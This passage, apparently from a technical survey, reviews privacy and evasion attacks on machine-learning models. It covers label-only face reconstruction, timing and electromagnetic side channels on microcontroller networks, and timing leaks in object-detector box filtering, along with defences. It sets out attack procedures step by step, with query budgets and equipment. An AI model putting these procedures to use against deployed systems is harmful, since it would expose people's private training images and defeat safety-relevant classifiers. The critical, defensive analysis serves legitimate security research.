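| CelebA | 32.0% | 82.0% | 1.7% | 75.7% | 46.0% |
| PubFig83 | 24.0% | 62.0% | 2.0% | 66.0% | 80.0% |
| FaceScrub | 19.0% | 48.0% | 0.5% | 35.7% | 39.2% |

BREP-MI came close to the best white-box attack on CelebA and beat it on PubFig83. It also far outperformed LB-MI, which trains a network to turn scores back into images but has no image generator to keep them face-like. This lead does not mean that labels are more useful than scores, since an attacker with scores could ignore them and run BREP-MI.

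The choice of public photographs for training the generator matters a great deal. Switching to FFHQ cut the success rate on CelebA by almost 30 percentage points. The switch helped on PubFig83, because PubFig83 had left only 33 people for training the generator, compared with 9,177 for CelebA.

Kahla and colleagues report that their attack takes 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. That figure can hardly include the stopping rule, which alone takes 32,000 queries (1,000 rounds of 32). A later count that includes the search for starting images is about 18 million queries for the CelebA attack, or about 60,000 per person if it covers the same 300 people.

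### Copying the model first

That count comes from Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*. Their attack, LOKT, uses labels to train a surrogate model, then runs a white-box attack on it.

Training a surrogate model on public photographs labelled by the target model works badly. Some people in the private data resemble hardly anyone in the public photographs, so the surrogate gets almost no examples for them. In one test, only 5.9% of reconstructions made with this method succeeded.

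LOKT therefore trains a generator and a classifier together. The generator takes random numbers and a private person's identity and produces a face. The target model labels that face, and the classifier learns from the label. The generator learns to make faces that the classifier assigns to the requested person, so it gradually supplies examples of people whom the public photographs barely cover. In the same test, this raised the success rate to 42.1%. A stronger white-box attack and several surrogates raised it to 93.9%, compared with 73.9% for BREP-MI. LOKT used 12.7 million queries in all.

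A surrogate trained on labels has no access to the target's confidence scores, but faces that scored highly on the surrogate mostly scored highly on the target too. Nguyen and colleagues explain that networks learn clear, typical examples first, and the target also tends to score those highly.

Both attacks still need a great many queries. *From Head to Tail* (2025) considers it unfeasible to run a label-only attack on every person in a large system, and instead aims to expose as many people as possible with few queries. It focuses on the people whose labels the model assigns most often to generated faces.

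Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, ran BREP-MI on an iris-recognition model whose numbers they rounded to about 4.5 bits. Such rounding can block the target's gradients, which BREP-MI does not need. The attack succeeded in 63.3% of cases, counting only images that both the target and a second model recognised. A defence that alters the model's output probabilities cut this to 37.3%. BREP-MI sees only labels, so the defence can work only by changing some of them, and it lowered the model's accuracy from 92.8% to 87.6%.

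*Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes to hide the signal by making predictions indistinguishable within a neighbourhood of each input. BREP-MI widens its sampling sphere when all the labels agree, so the neighbourhoods would probably have to be large to stop it.

### What a reconstructed face proves

A second classifier can identify an image as a particular person even if the image does not look like them. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of classifier with Gemini 2.0, a general model that handles images and text. They showed Gemini each reconstruction next to four real photographs of the target and asked whether they were all of the same person. The table gives three of the 27 cases, all white-box attacks.

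| Attack | Private photographs | Public images | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces (faces in artworks) | 72.5% | 1.6% |

Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to images that get the target person's label without looking like that person, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples. Other models trained on the same data, including the second classifier, often give such images the same label. In one test, the second classifier assigned the target's identity to 89% of the reconstructions that Gemini had rejected, but to only 0.9% of ordinary photographs of other people.

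Gemini also wrongly accepted some images, 15% in one comparison with human judgement and 23% in another, while the second classifier wrongly accepted 44%. Even so, the attack success rates measured with Gemini stayed below 80% in every case. Ho and colleagues also found high false-positive rates for BREP-MI with labels only. They did not test LOKT, but its 93.9% success rate is open to the same doubt, because its final stage runs PLG-MI on the surrogates and a second classifier judges the result. People chose LOKT's face over BREP-MI's as the closer likeness 64.3% of the time, but they did not say whether either was a good likeness.

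An attacker who sees only labels may recover a good likeness of a person but cannot single out a particular training photograph, because the model returns the same label for every picture of that person that it recognises. Liu and Zhu distinguish recovering a representative image of a person from reconstructing a specific input, and they give the attacker scores or internal features for the second task. The recovered image also depends on what the generator learned from public data, which can supply a plausible background, hairstyle or age that appears in none of the private pictures.

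The harm depends on what a class contains. If it contains one person, a typical image may be enough to recognise them. If it contains thousands of patients with the same disease, the typical image need not resemble any of them, though *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) points out that it might still depict a rare medical condition.

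## Microcontrollers: adversarial examples from activation timing and electromagnetic signals

Many products run a small neural network on a microcontroller, a cheap single-chip computer that does one operation at a time. An attacker who has the product in hand can observe more than the label by timing each prediction or placing a probe over the chip. One group of researchers built adversarial examples using measurements of how long the network's activation functions took, and another used logits recovered from the chip's electromagnetic field.

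### Why an active unit takes longer

Each unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum *z* to an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, returns *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit is active if its output is above zero.

A programmer may write ReLU as a branch that copies *z* if *z* > 0 and otherwise writes 0. The processor jumps to another instruction in one case and continues to the next instruction in the other, and jumping takes longer. *Timing Black-Box Attacks* (Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino, 2021) studied this on an ARM Cortex-M4, where ReLU takes two clock cycles longer for positive inputs. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) timed ReLU on another Cortex-M4 and measured about 20.9 microseconds for positive inputs and 20.6 for the others. That chip ran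 at 7 MHz, so the gap is again about two cycles.

If a layer has *α* active and *β* inactive units, and these take *t*α and *t*β each, its activation functions take

*T* = *α*·*t*α + *β*·*t*β.

A layer with *α* active units and *β* inactive units takes *α*·*t*α + *β*·*t*β to compute its activations, where *t*α and *t*β are the times for one unit of each kind. The number of units, *P* = *α* + *β*, is fixed, so this equals *P*·*t*β + *α*·(*t*α − *t*β) and rises linearly with the number of active units. The times of all the layers add up. On a 120 MHz chip, each additional active unit adds two cycles, or 17 nanoseconds.

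Whether a unit computes faster when active or inactive depends on the chip and the code. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) found that ReLU was faster for positive inputs on an ATmega328P, the processor of the Arduino Uno. Sigmoid, another activation function, also tends to be faster when the unit is active. An attacker who does not know which case is faster can try both possibilities.

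### Choosing each pixel's sign by the clock

Nakai and colleagues' attack is untargeted and works as follows.

1. Add *ε* to one pixel value, run the network and note the time.
2. Restore the pixel, subtract *ε* from it instead, and time the network again.
3. Keep the sign that made the network slower.
4. Do this for every pixel value, then apply all the chosen signs to the original image at once.
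5. If the label has not changed, increase *ε* by 0.05 and start again.

If adding *ε* to a pixel leaves 103 units active and subtracting it leaves 98, the first run takes ten cycles (83 nanoseconds) longer, so the attacker brightens that pixel.

The attack uses the number of active units as a stand-in for the score. To justify this, Nakai and colleagues took a network for MNIST digits and forced randomly chosen units in its first layer to be active or inactive. The score of the correct class fell as the number of active units moved away from its normal value, and it fell most when the number rose. The count is a rougher guide than a gradient, because an attacker can't tell from it which wrong label the image is approaching, or whether an active unit supports the correct class or opposes it, since both kinds slow the network equally.

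The table gives the *ε* at which the label first changed, averaged over 1,000 images for each network. The MNIST network has three hidden layers with 224 units in total, and the CIFAR-10 network is convolutional.

| Data | Board and processor | Network's accuracy | Timing attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FRDM-K64F, Cortex-M4 | 97.47% | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | NUCLEO-F767ZI, Cortex-M7 | 81.96% | 0.26 | 0.44 |

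An MNIST attack that succeeds at *ε* = 0.15 takes 4,704 queries (784 pixels × 2 signs × 3 sizes of *ε*). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so by the same calculation an attack that ends at the average *ε* of 0.26 takes about 32,000 queries.

### Does the clock beat the label?

The only attack Nakai and colleagues ran for comparison was random noise. They contrast their 4,704 queries with the 23,000 to 300,000 that attacks without scores need on MNIST, figures they took from Cheng and colleagues' paper on OPT, the early ray-search attack. OPT also keeps shrinking its change to the image after it has fooled the network, whereas the timing attack stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image. By the time Nakai and colleagues published, HopSkipJump had fooled a distilled network on 86% of MNIST images with 1,000 queries and a limit of 0.3 on the change.

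The comparison looks worse for the timing attack on CIFAR-10. RayS fooled an undefended network on 54% of images with 5,000 queries and changes limited to 0.01. The timing attack's average change was 26 times that limit. The networks differ, so the exact ratio means little, but a gap this large makes it unlikely that timing alone guides an attack on photographs better than labels do.

It is also hard to see how the timing measurements could detect one extra active unit. A program on a connected PC sent each image over a serial cable and timed the reply with the PC's clock, so the measured time included the delays of the serial connection. The overhead that Nakai and colleagues report for their countermeasure implies that one run of the MNIST network took roughly 0.2 seconds. One extra active unit changes that time by less than one part in ten million, and the count of 4,704 queries allows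 only one run for each combination of pixel, sign and size.

Two controls nevertheless suggest that the times carried information. When Nakai and colleagues kept the faster sign for each pixel instead of the slower one, the attack on the ReLU network needed a larger *ε*. On the sigmoid network, keeping the faster sign worked better, as the theory predicts.

The second control was a ReLU that takes the same time for every input. They added two instructions that do nothing to the faster path, which cost 56 bytes of program and at most about 2 microseconds per run. On ten test digits, the average *ε* rose from 0.135 to 0.38, above the 0.27 that random noise needed. On 1,000 digits, the attack did about as badly as noise. (The assembly code in the paper lacks a jump past its last line, so as printed it would return negative inputs unchanged. This is probably a slip in the printing, but it leaves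 the exact balance of cycles unclear.)

The attack also did no better than noise against two accelerators, a Jetson Nano with a graphics processor and Google's Coral Edge TPU. Both compute many activation functions in parallel, so the total time does not depend on how many units are active. Nakai and colleagues expect timing to leak this information on accelerators that skip inactive units to save time, but did not test one.

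### From activation times to weights

An attacker who can time each ReLU separately can do much more than one who can time only the whole run. Maji and colleagues got these times from a chip's power draw, which shows when each operation starts and ends. They set all but one of a unit's inputs to zero and raised the remaining input step by step from 0 to 255. The ReLU time changes when the unit's sum crosses zero. In one example, the weight is −3 and the bias, a constant added to the sum, is 108, so the sum crosses zero at an input of 108/3 = 36.

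One crossing gives only the ratio of bias to weight. But with 4-bit weights and 8-bit biases, few pairs are possible, and the crossings for several inputs together usually identify one bias. After recovering the first layer, the attacker moves on to the next. On a two-layer MNIST network, Maji and colleagues recovered whole-number weights exactly and floating-point weights to within 1%. With the recovered weights, the attacker has white-box access and can compute gradients on their own computer, so a pixel-by-pixel timing search is unnecessary.

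A later attack needs no physical access to the machine. In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) attacked a network inside Intel SGX, an encrypted enclave meant to keep a program secret even from the server's owner. Their attacker controls the operating system, interrupts the enclave after every instruction and counts how many each activation function executes. With about 20 queries per parameter, the attack recovered the first layer of a small network with an average error below 1%, but it recovered deeper layers only partially.

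### Timing a random forest

Decision trees leak information through timing for a related reason. Each tree in a random forest applies a series of yes/no tests to the input, and some paths through the tree are longer than others. If a small change to the input sends it down a path of eight tests instead of three, the forest takes longer to answer, even if its majority vote stays the same. An attacker who measures the time can therefore detect changes inside the model that don't affect the label.

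Dan, Shibahara and Takahashi (2021), in *Timing Attack on Random Forests*, used response times to make adversarial examples. Their attacker sees labels and response times and searches with an evolution strategy, which tries many random variations of an input and moves towards those with the best response times. The search tolerates errors in individual measurements. The attack succeeded more often than a leading label-only attack, a comparison that Nakai and colleagues did not make. Limiting the depth of the trees may weaken the attack, because path lengths then vary less, but it also makes the forest less accurate.

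### Reading logits from the softmax

Recording the electromagnetic field around a chip gives thousands of measurements per run, compared with one from timing, because the field changes with each instruction and the data it handles. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*, Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2023) used electromagnetic signals to recover the logits, which gives a label-only attacker access to the model's scores.

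The target was a ten-class MNIST network running on a 216 MHz Cortex-M7 with NNOM, an open-source framework for microcontrollers. The network stored its logits as 8-bit integers, so each has 256 possible values. NNOM's softmax first finds the largest logit by loading the logits from memory one at a time and comparing each with the largest so far. Each load moves the logit's bits through the chip, and the chip's electromagnetic field depends on those bits.

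The attacker first profiles a copy of the device.

1. Run NNOM on the copy and record the field during the softmax, together with the true logits. Coqueret and colleagues recorded 1.9 million such traces of 31,000 samples each.
2. Change NNOM's source code on the copy so that all logit values occur equally often. In normal use most logits are low, and the attacker would see too few examples of high ones.
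3. For each logit, keep only the moments at which the signal varies with its value. This left between 774 and 8,840 samples per trace.
4. Train a neural network to predict the logit from the trace.

The attacker sends the same image to the target several times and combines the predictions from the traces by adding the logarithms of the probabilities. If each trace makes the true value three times as likely as a rival, five independent traces make it 243 times as likely.

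They compared three ways of interpreting the traces. A template attack, which assumes that the signal for each logit value follows a bell curve, recovered about 66% of the logits with 11 traces and always missed one of the ten. A simple logistic regression recovered about 80% with 10 traces. The neural network recovered every logit within five traces.

Coqueret and colleagues then fed the logits to ZOO, a score-based attack from 2017 that estimates each component of the gradient from the scores at two slightly different inputs. They counted five traces for each of at most 10,000 iterations, or up to 50,000 traces per adversarial example. That looks too low, since estimating a single component requires two inputs and therefore ten traces.

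For comparison, they trained a substitute model of the same architecture on 6,000 images that the target had labelled. They then made adversarial examples on the substitute with a white-box attack and tried them on the target.

| Method | Examples that fooled the target | Average L2 distance | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered logits and ZOO | 100% | 7.54 | 1.9 million |
| Substitute model | 56.61% | 5.80 | 6,000 |

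The 100% figure follows from how ZOO works, because it attacks the target itself and any adversarial example it produces has already fooled the target. The figure excludes images for which ZOO finds no adversarial example, and Coqueret and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 iterations are sometimes too few.

The changes are also large. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 7.54 over 784 pixels means that a typical pixel changes by 27% of the brightness range, and a distance of 5.80 means 21%. Coqueret and colleagues attribute this to the rounding of inputs to 8 bits, which removes small changes.

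### What the recovered logits are worth

Coqueret and colleagues left a comparison with the Boundary Attack for future work. On an ordinary MNIST network, the Boundary Attack's typical change was 6%. That network did not round its inputs to 8 bits, so the comparison is rough, but the results do not show that the recovered logits produced better adversarial examples than labels would have.

Labels also take fewer runs to collect. At the boundary, 157 labels are as useful as 100 exact scores, but recovering those scores takes 500 runs if each set takes five. HopSkipJump's binary search adds about 20 queries per round, so labels still need far fewer runs. Rounded logits are even less useful than exact ones, because a small change to the input may not change them at all.

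Recovered logits are more useful to an attacker who sees no output. An alarm that reacts to only one class, or a controller that uses the prediction internally, may never show its label, which a decision-based attack needs. Coqueret and colleagues' method needs only electromagnetic measurements. The logits also allow other attacks that require scores, such as copying the model and possibly membership inference, for which power measurements may also help.

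An attacker with many targets may not need to repeat the profiling for each one. The profile is specific to the board and to NNOM's softmax, not to one neural network, so it should also work on other classifiers that run on the same combination. No two chips emit exactly the same signal, though, and Coqueret and colleagues do not report testing how well a profile made on one board works on another of the same type.

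### What the attacker has to get hold of

| | Activation timing | Logits from the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A clock on a connected computer | Probe, amplifier and fast oscilloscope |
| Access to the target | Feed it images and time the answers | Feed it images with a probe close to the chip |
| Copy of the device | Not needed | Needed, with modified software |
| Prior knowledge | None about the network | Type of board and software framework |
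| Label | Needed to tell when the attack has succeeded | Not needed |

Both teams had help that an outsider would lack. Coqueret and colleagues added a signal that marked the start and end of the softmax, though they say the softmax's pattern is easy to recognise in the trace. They also compiled NNOM without optimisation. Nakai and colleagues suggest that an attacker could modify the code that calls the network to time it, or infer the time from power or electromagnetic measurements.

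The attacker may not need physical access to the victim's device. In one of Nakai and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker buys a product, uses it to prepare an adversarial image and sends that image to other products that run the same model. A text scanner, for instance, would misread a document that looks normal. A lock on the victim's device does not prevent this attack.

Recent research has focused on recovering weights and private inputs rather than logits for adversarial examples. According to *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), researchers have extended electromagnetic weight extraction from microcontrollers to graphics processors. *Kraken* (2026) covers near-field attacks and far-field attacks, which don't require a probe right next to the chip. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) applies physical measurements to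 language models running on local devices.

### Constant-time activation functions

The obvious defence against activation timing is to compute the activation function without a branch, so that the processor executes the same instructions for positive and negative inputs. Maji and colleagues do this for ReLU on an 8-bit number *z* by copying its sign bit into all eight positions, inverting the result to form a mask, and taking the bitwise AND of the mask and *z*. The mask is eight ones for *z* = 123, which leaves 123 unchanged, and eight zeros for *z* = −123, which makes the output 0.

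Other activation functions are harder because standard libraries take shortcuts for very large or very small inputs. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, replace tanh with a fixed fraction:

tanh(*x*) ≈ *x* · (1 + 5*x*²/39 + 2*x*⁴/715 + *x*⁶/135135) / (1 + 6*x*²/13 + 10*x*⁴/429 + 4*x*⁶/19305).

At *x* = 1, this gives 0.7616, correct to four decimal places. The calculation always uses the same additions and multiplications and one division, and a mask then sets the result to the limiting value for large inputs. Sigmoid follows from the identity sigmoid(*x*) = (1 + tanh(*x*/2))/2, and GELU and Swish are derived similarly. On a Cortex-M4, these four functions and ReLU each took exactly 108 cycles for every input tested between −500 and 500, so the timing also hides which function the network uses.

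Source code alone does not guarantee this, because a compiler may add or remove branches when it translates the code into machine instructions. Spielman and colleagues found that ReLU in one version of TensorFlow for small devices had a branch when they compiled it without optimisation, but none at the default setting. The developers had not planned the absence of a branch as a protection. Tyvodar and colleagues also warn that optimising a whole program at once can undo their masks. A manufacturer therefore has to measure the finished program.

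Random delays are an alternative. Breier and colleagues added a random delay of several milliseconds to each activation function, and a standard statistical test on 5,000 runs per group no longer found a leak. They put the slowdown at 2.8% to 11% for a unit with 4,096 inputs, but by their timings, the delay would make a unit with 128 inputs take about three times as long.

Tyvodar and colleagues broke this defence with a template attack, which compares the measured times with reference measurements, but their attack aimed to recognise the activation function. ReLU and sigmoid differ by about 0.43 milliseconds on Breier and colleagues' chip, whereas an active and an inactive ReLU differ by only 0.0003 milliseconds. The random delays have a standard deviation of about 3.2 milliseconds. Averaging about 55 runs reduces this noise to the size of the larger difference, but reducing it to the size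 of the smaller one would take more than 100 million runs. Random delays could therefore still stop Nakai and colleagues' attack, though constant-time code does so with far less overhead.

Neither defence protects against a probe. The mask in Maji and colleagues' ReLU is all ones or all zeros, and these draw different amounts of power, so a statistical test could tell positive from negative inputs after little more than 25 measurements. Removing the softmax would not stop Coqueret and colleagues' attack, because a device that returns only a label still has to find the largest logit, and the loads that leak happen during that search.

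The usual protection against power and electromagnetic measurements is cryptographic masking, in which the chip splits each secret value into random parts, such as *r* and *z* − *r*, and processes them separately so that neither part alone reveals *z*. Breier and colleagues cite a fully masked hardware design for neural networks that was only 3.5% slower but needed 5.9 times the chip area. A manufacturer using ready-made microcontrollers cannot add such circuits and must rely on software. The only software defence of this kind that Breier and colleagues knew of in 2023 shuffles the order of the multiplications within each unit but does not change the softmax.

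## Object detectors: evasion and dataset inference from the running time of box filtering

The attackers who timed microcontrollers needed physical access to the device. In *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023) timed object detectors, which they could do over a network. An object detector returns a label and a rectangle, called a bounding box, for each object it finds in a picture. Many detectors first propose far too many boxes and then remove the duplicates. Removing them takes longer when the neural network is more confident, so the running time reveals information that the labels do not.

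### How a detector removes duplicate boxes

Biton and colleagues studied YOLOv3, which belongs to a widely used family of detectors. Its network proposes boxes all over the picture and gives each a confidence score. The detector discards boxes that score below a threshold, but a clearly visible object usually still has several boxes in slightly different positions. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces these to one per object.

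1. Move the box with the highest score to the final list.
2. Compare it with every box that remains, and delete those that overlap it too much.
3. Repeat until no boxes remain.

The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes measure 10 by 10 pixels and one lies two pixels to the right of the other, they share 80 of the 120 pixels they cover, which gives 0.67. With a limit of 0.5, NMS would delete the box with the lower score.

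In each round, NMS compares one box with all the others that remain, and there is one round per object. With *o* objects and *B* boxes, it therefore makes about *o* × *B* comparisons. Because the list of boxes shrinks each round, the exact count is *B*(*o* + 1)/2 − *o* if every object has the same number of boxes.

Suppose 12 boxes around a dog score above the threshold, and after a slight change to the picture only 3 do. NMS then makes 2 comparisons instead of 11, although the detector still returns "dog". The attacker learns from the shorter running time that the change lowered the network's confidence. Biton and colleagues found that the network takes the same time however many objects a picture contains, so for pictures of the same size, differences in the total time come from the filtering.

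### Making the signal larger

Nine comparisons take very little time, but the attacker can increase the number by tiling, or submitting a picture made of many copies of the object. With *k* copies and *b* boxes per copy, NMS makes *bk*(*k* + 1)/2 − *k* comparisons, because each copy adds *b* boxes and another round in which NMS compares one box with all those that remain.

Biton and colleagues tested this on 1,500 pictures from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They cropped the pictures to single objects and measured the rank correlation between the number of boxes and the filtering time. A correlation of 1 would mean that both quantities put the pictures in the same order. The table also shows how many extra comparisons the formula gives for one more box per copy.

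| Picture submitted | Extra comparisons | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 × 3 copies | 45 | 0.86 |
| 7 × 7 copies | 1,225 | 0.90 |

The correlation rises only modestly, but it measures order, not the size of the differences. Larger differences matter more to an attacker whose measurements are noisy.

The direct evidence that confidence affects running time is more limited. Biton and colleagues chose 12 pictures with different confidence scores, repeated each 140 times in one large picture, and found a strong relationship between score and running time.

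An outsider can time only the whole response, so they need to subtract the network's running time to isolate the filtering time. Biton and colleagues estimated the network's time by submitting 78 all-black pictures of various sizes, which contain no objects and so take almost no time to filter. They fitted a straight line to the times and used it to predict the network's time for any picture size. Subtracting this prediction from the total gave estimates close to the true filtering times.

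Biton and colleagues repeated the test with a program that sent pictures over HTTP, through a virtual private network, to a server running YOLOv3. The correlations were only slightly lower than in the local test. The server had no graphics card, and they left the effect of network traffic for future work, so the test does not show how well the method works against a busy commercial service.

Tiling also depends on how the service prepares pictures. If it shrinks every upload to a fixed size, the copies shrink too, and the detector may miss some of them.

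### Hiding an object by the clock

In the evasion attack, the attacker wants the detector to miss an object. They see the labels and the time each answer takes, but no confidence scores. They crop the picture to the object and repeat five steps.

1. Submit the current crop and stop if the detector no longer finds the object. Otherwise, tile the crop and time the detector on the result.
2. Make 20 candidates by adding random noise to the crop, up to 25 brightness levels out of 255 in either direction.
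3. Tile each candidate and time the detector on it.
4. Give each candidate's noise a weight equal to the time it saved, divided by the sum of all 20 time differences without their signs. Noise that made the detector slower gets a negative weight.
5. Add up the weighted noise, scale the sum to an L2 length of 0.5, and add it to the crop.

Suppose the tiled crop takes 10.0 seconds and three candidates take 9.7, 10.1 and 10.0 seconds. The differences are 0.3, −0.1 and 0, and the weights are 0.75, −0.25 and 0. The attack moves mostly in the direction of the first candidate's noise and slightly away from the second's.

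This method closely resembles estimating a gradient from scores, with the running time as a substitute for the score, although Biton and colleagues call it a genetic algorithm. A crop of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 values, so by the formula for exact scores, 20 candidates in a single round give a direction with a cosine of only 0.026 to the true gradient. Over many rounds, the components along the gradient add up and the perpendicular ones mostly cancel. After 500 rounds with a perfect signal, the accumulated change would have a cosine of about 0.5 to the gradient.

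On 280 COCO pictures, the timing attack needed clearly smaller L2 distances to hide the same share of objects than a version that did not use the time. It also worked better on pictures for which the detector found more of the tiled copies. This supports the explanation that the timing signal helps the attack, since more detected copies make that signal stronger. In a separate test on 100 pictures, shorter steps led to smaller changes.

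Biton and colleagues do not report how many queries the attack took, but the settings imply a large number. A step of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 255 is about 0.002 on the scale from 0 to 1, so reaching an L2 distance of 1 on that second scale would take at least 510 rounds, or more than 11,000 runs of the detector. In practice it would take more, because the steps do not all point the same way. Most of those runs are on tiled pictures, which take longer to process.

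### What the comparison leaves open

The version without timing is the same algorithm with different weights and no tiling, not an established decision-based attack. It gives a candidate a weight of 1/20 if the detector misses the object and −1/20 if the detector finds it.

At the start, the detector usually finds the object in all 20 candidates. Every weight is then −1/20, so the update is the negative of the average of 20 random patterns and contains no information about where the boundary lies. The algorithm still scales this update to the full step length and adds it to the crop, which therefore accumulates random changes that do not help the attack.

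The updates remain poor when the first candidate escapes detection. Its noise pattern has a weight of 1/20, but the other 19 patterns, each with a weight of −1/20, add up to a random pattern about √19 ≈ 4.4 times as long as its contribution. HopSkipJump avoids both problems by subtracting the average answer from each answer. If one of 20 candidates escaped, its noise would then have 19 times the weight of each of the others.

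Biton and colleagues' baseline also starts from the original picture, where labels are least informative, whereas the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump start from a picture that the model already gets wrong.

The comparison therefore shows that running time can guide an attack from a starting point where labels cannot, but not that measuring it leads to smaller changes than a good label-only attack would find. Biton and colleagues say that theirs was the first decision-based attack on an object detector, so they had no existing one to copy. But HopSkipJump needs only a yes/no answer, and it could use whether the detector still finds the object. A fair test would give both attacks the same number of detector runs or the same total running time.

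An attacker could also combine the two methods, using running time to find a picture that escapes detection and then using labels to bring it closer to the original. The timing attack stops as soon as the object disappears, so the second stage may be able to reduce the change further.

### Dataset inference from time alone

A detector tends to be more confident about pictures it was trained on, so it should produce more boxes for them, which take longer to filter. Biton and colleagues used the filtering time to test whether a whole set of pictures was in the training data. The attacker only needs to measure how long the answer takes to arrive, without seeing any labels or boxes.

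They trained YOLO to find people, using 2,000 COCO pictures with at least one person in each. Its mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, was 48.7%, compared with a published 55.3% for YOLO. They then tiled those 2,000 pictures and 2,000 other COCO pictures in a 5 × 5 pattern, timed the detector on each, and subtracted the network's predicted running time to get the filtering time. Filtering took at least 75 seconds for 6.8% of the training pictures and 2.9% of the others.

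This is a poor membership test for a single picture. If half the pictures were members, an attacker who guesses "member" whenever the filtering takes at least 75 seconds would be right only 52% of the time. To test a whole set, the attacker calculates the share of slow pictures and checks whether it is closer to the share among known members or among known non-members. The midpoint between the two measured shares is 4.85%.

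The test takes one query per picture, whereas the Blind Walk takes up to 300 per record.

### How many pictures the test needs

Running the whole attack many times would take too long, so Biton and colleagues calculated a limit on its false-positive rate from the Chernoff bound. This limits how often a count strays far from its average. If *X* counts how many of *n* independent pictures are slow, *μ* is its average and *δ* is between 0 and 1, then

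P(|*X* − *μ*| ≥ *δμ*) ≤ 2*e*^(−*μδ*²/3).

For a set of *n* pictures with a true slow share of *p*, the average is *np*. The probability that the measured share is wrong by at least *h* is therefore at most

2*e*^(−*nh*²/(3*p*)).

They set *h* to a quarter of the gap between the two rates, or 0.975 percentage points. The measured shares for the known members, the known non-members and the set under test could each be wrong. Suppose the set under test contains only non-members. If all three shares are within *h* of their true values, the worst case is a tie, with measured shares of 5.825% for the known members, 1.925% for the known non-members and 3.875%, exactly halfway between them, for the set under test. With any smaller errors, the attacker correctly concludes that the set was not in the training data. The false-positive rate is therefore at most the sum of the three shares' probabilities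 of being off by *h* or more.

This limit is of little use for an experiment of this size. With 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members, the first two terms are 0.79 and 0.22, which already add up to more than 1. If all three sets are the same size, each needs about 8,000 pictures to bring the limit down to 5%. Biton and colleagues emphasise that the limit falls exponentially with the size of the tested set, but this happens only if the two known sets grow as well.

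The Chernoff bound is very cautious, however. A normal approximation gives a more realistic estimate if the attacker knows the true rates. The measured share then varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the dividing line lies 1.95 percentage points from each rate. For an error rate of 5%, this distance must equal 1.645 standard deviations, so

*n* = (1.645 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / 0.0195)².

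- For 5% false positives, *p* is 0.029 and *n* is about 200.
- For 5% false negatives, *p* is 0.068 and *n* is about 450, because the share of slow pictures varies more among members.

With 200 pictures, the test would miss about 14% of the sets used in training. Its false-positive rate would be 7% by an exact binomial calculation, slightly higher than the 5% given by the approximation. The rate falls to about 1% with 450 pictures, and the attacker would need about 700 to reach 0.1%.

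### Known members, crowded pictures and the threshold

To learn the two rates, the attacker needs some pictures known to be in the training set and others known not to be. This is realistic if the developer has said that the detector was trained partly on a public collection, but much less so for a photographer who suspects that a company took their private pictures and knows nothing else about its training data. Biton and colleagues point out that shadow models can partly replace known members, but training these requires data similar to the target's. For a timing test, the shadow model would probably also have to run on hardware and software similar to the target's, or its times would not match.

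The pictures under test must also resemble the known ones. Biton and colleagues call this assumption conservative, because a set from a different source might be easier to recognise. That is true if the attacker only wants to find out where the data came from, but a developer who never used the set could still be wrongly accused of training on it. Filtering time rises with the number of objects, so crowded street scenes are slow whether or not the detector was trained on them. If 6% of an unused set were slow because the pictures were crowded, a test with 450 pictures would wrongly identify the set as training data about 85% of the time, and using more pictures would make this error more likely.

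Szyller and colleagues found the same weakness in the Blind Walk. Comparing the pictures with others that their owner held back at random would fix it here too.

Biton and colleagues chose the 75-second threshold after looking at the times of the 4,000 pictures, then calculated the 6.8% and 2.9% from the same pictures. This tends to exaggerate the difference, so a fresh set of pictures might show a smaller one. Reusing the pictures is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because it is about 78 pictures, nearly six times its standard deviation. An attacker would also have to choose a new threshold for every service, since the times depend on the computer, the code and the tiling.

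A filtering time of 75 seconds is unusual, and many services would cut off such a request long before it finished. Biton and colleagues took part of their code from a Python textbook, which may be one reason the filtering was so slow.

### Latency attacks and faster filters

Some attackers also use box filtering to slow a detector down. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira et al., 2023) created a single perturbation that adds phantom boxes to any picture while preserving the real detections. *Overload* (Chen, Chen et al., 2023) made two detectors take 11 to 13 times as long per picture on a Jetson NX, a small computer for edge devices. These attacks need knowledge of the model, and *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) reports a re-evaluation of four of them in which none carried over to other YOLO versions or sizes. As a defence, *Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang, Wang et al.)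 trained detectors to produce fewer phantom boxes, which brought the speed on one device back up from 13 to 43 frames per second.

The timings in this research suggest that the leak is much smaller in current software. In *Overload*, more than 20,000 boxes reached the filter on most pictures, yet one detector took only about 0.2 seconds in total. Chen and colleagues also found that filtering on a graphics processor takes roughly the same time for any small number of boxes, because fixed overheads dominate. The time grows with the square of the number of boxes only above some threshold. Timing the detector on an ordinary picture may therefore reveal nothing unless the attacker can tile the picture enough to pass that threshold.

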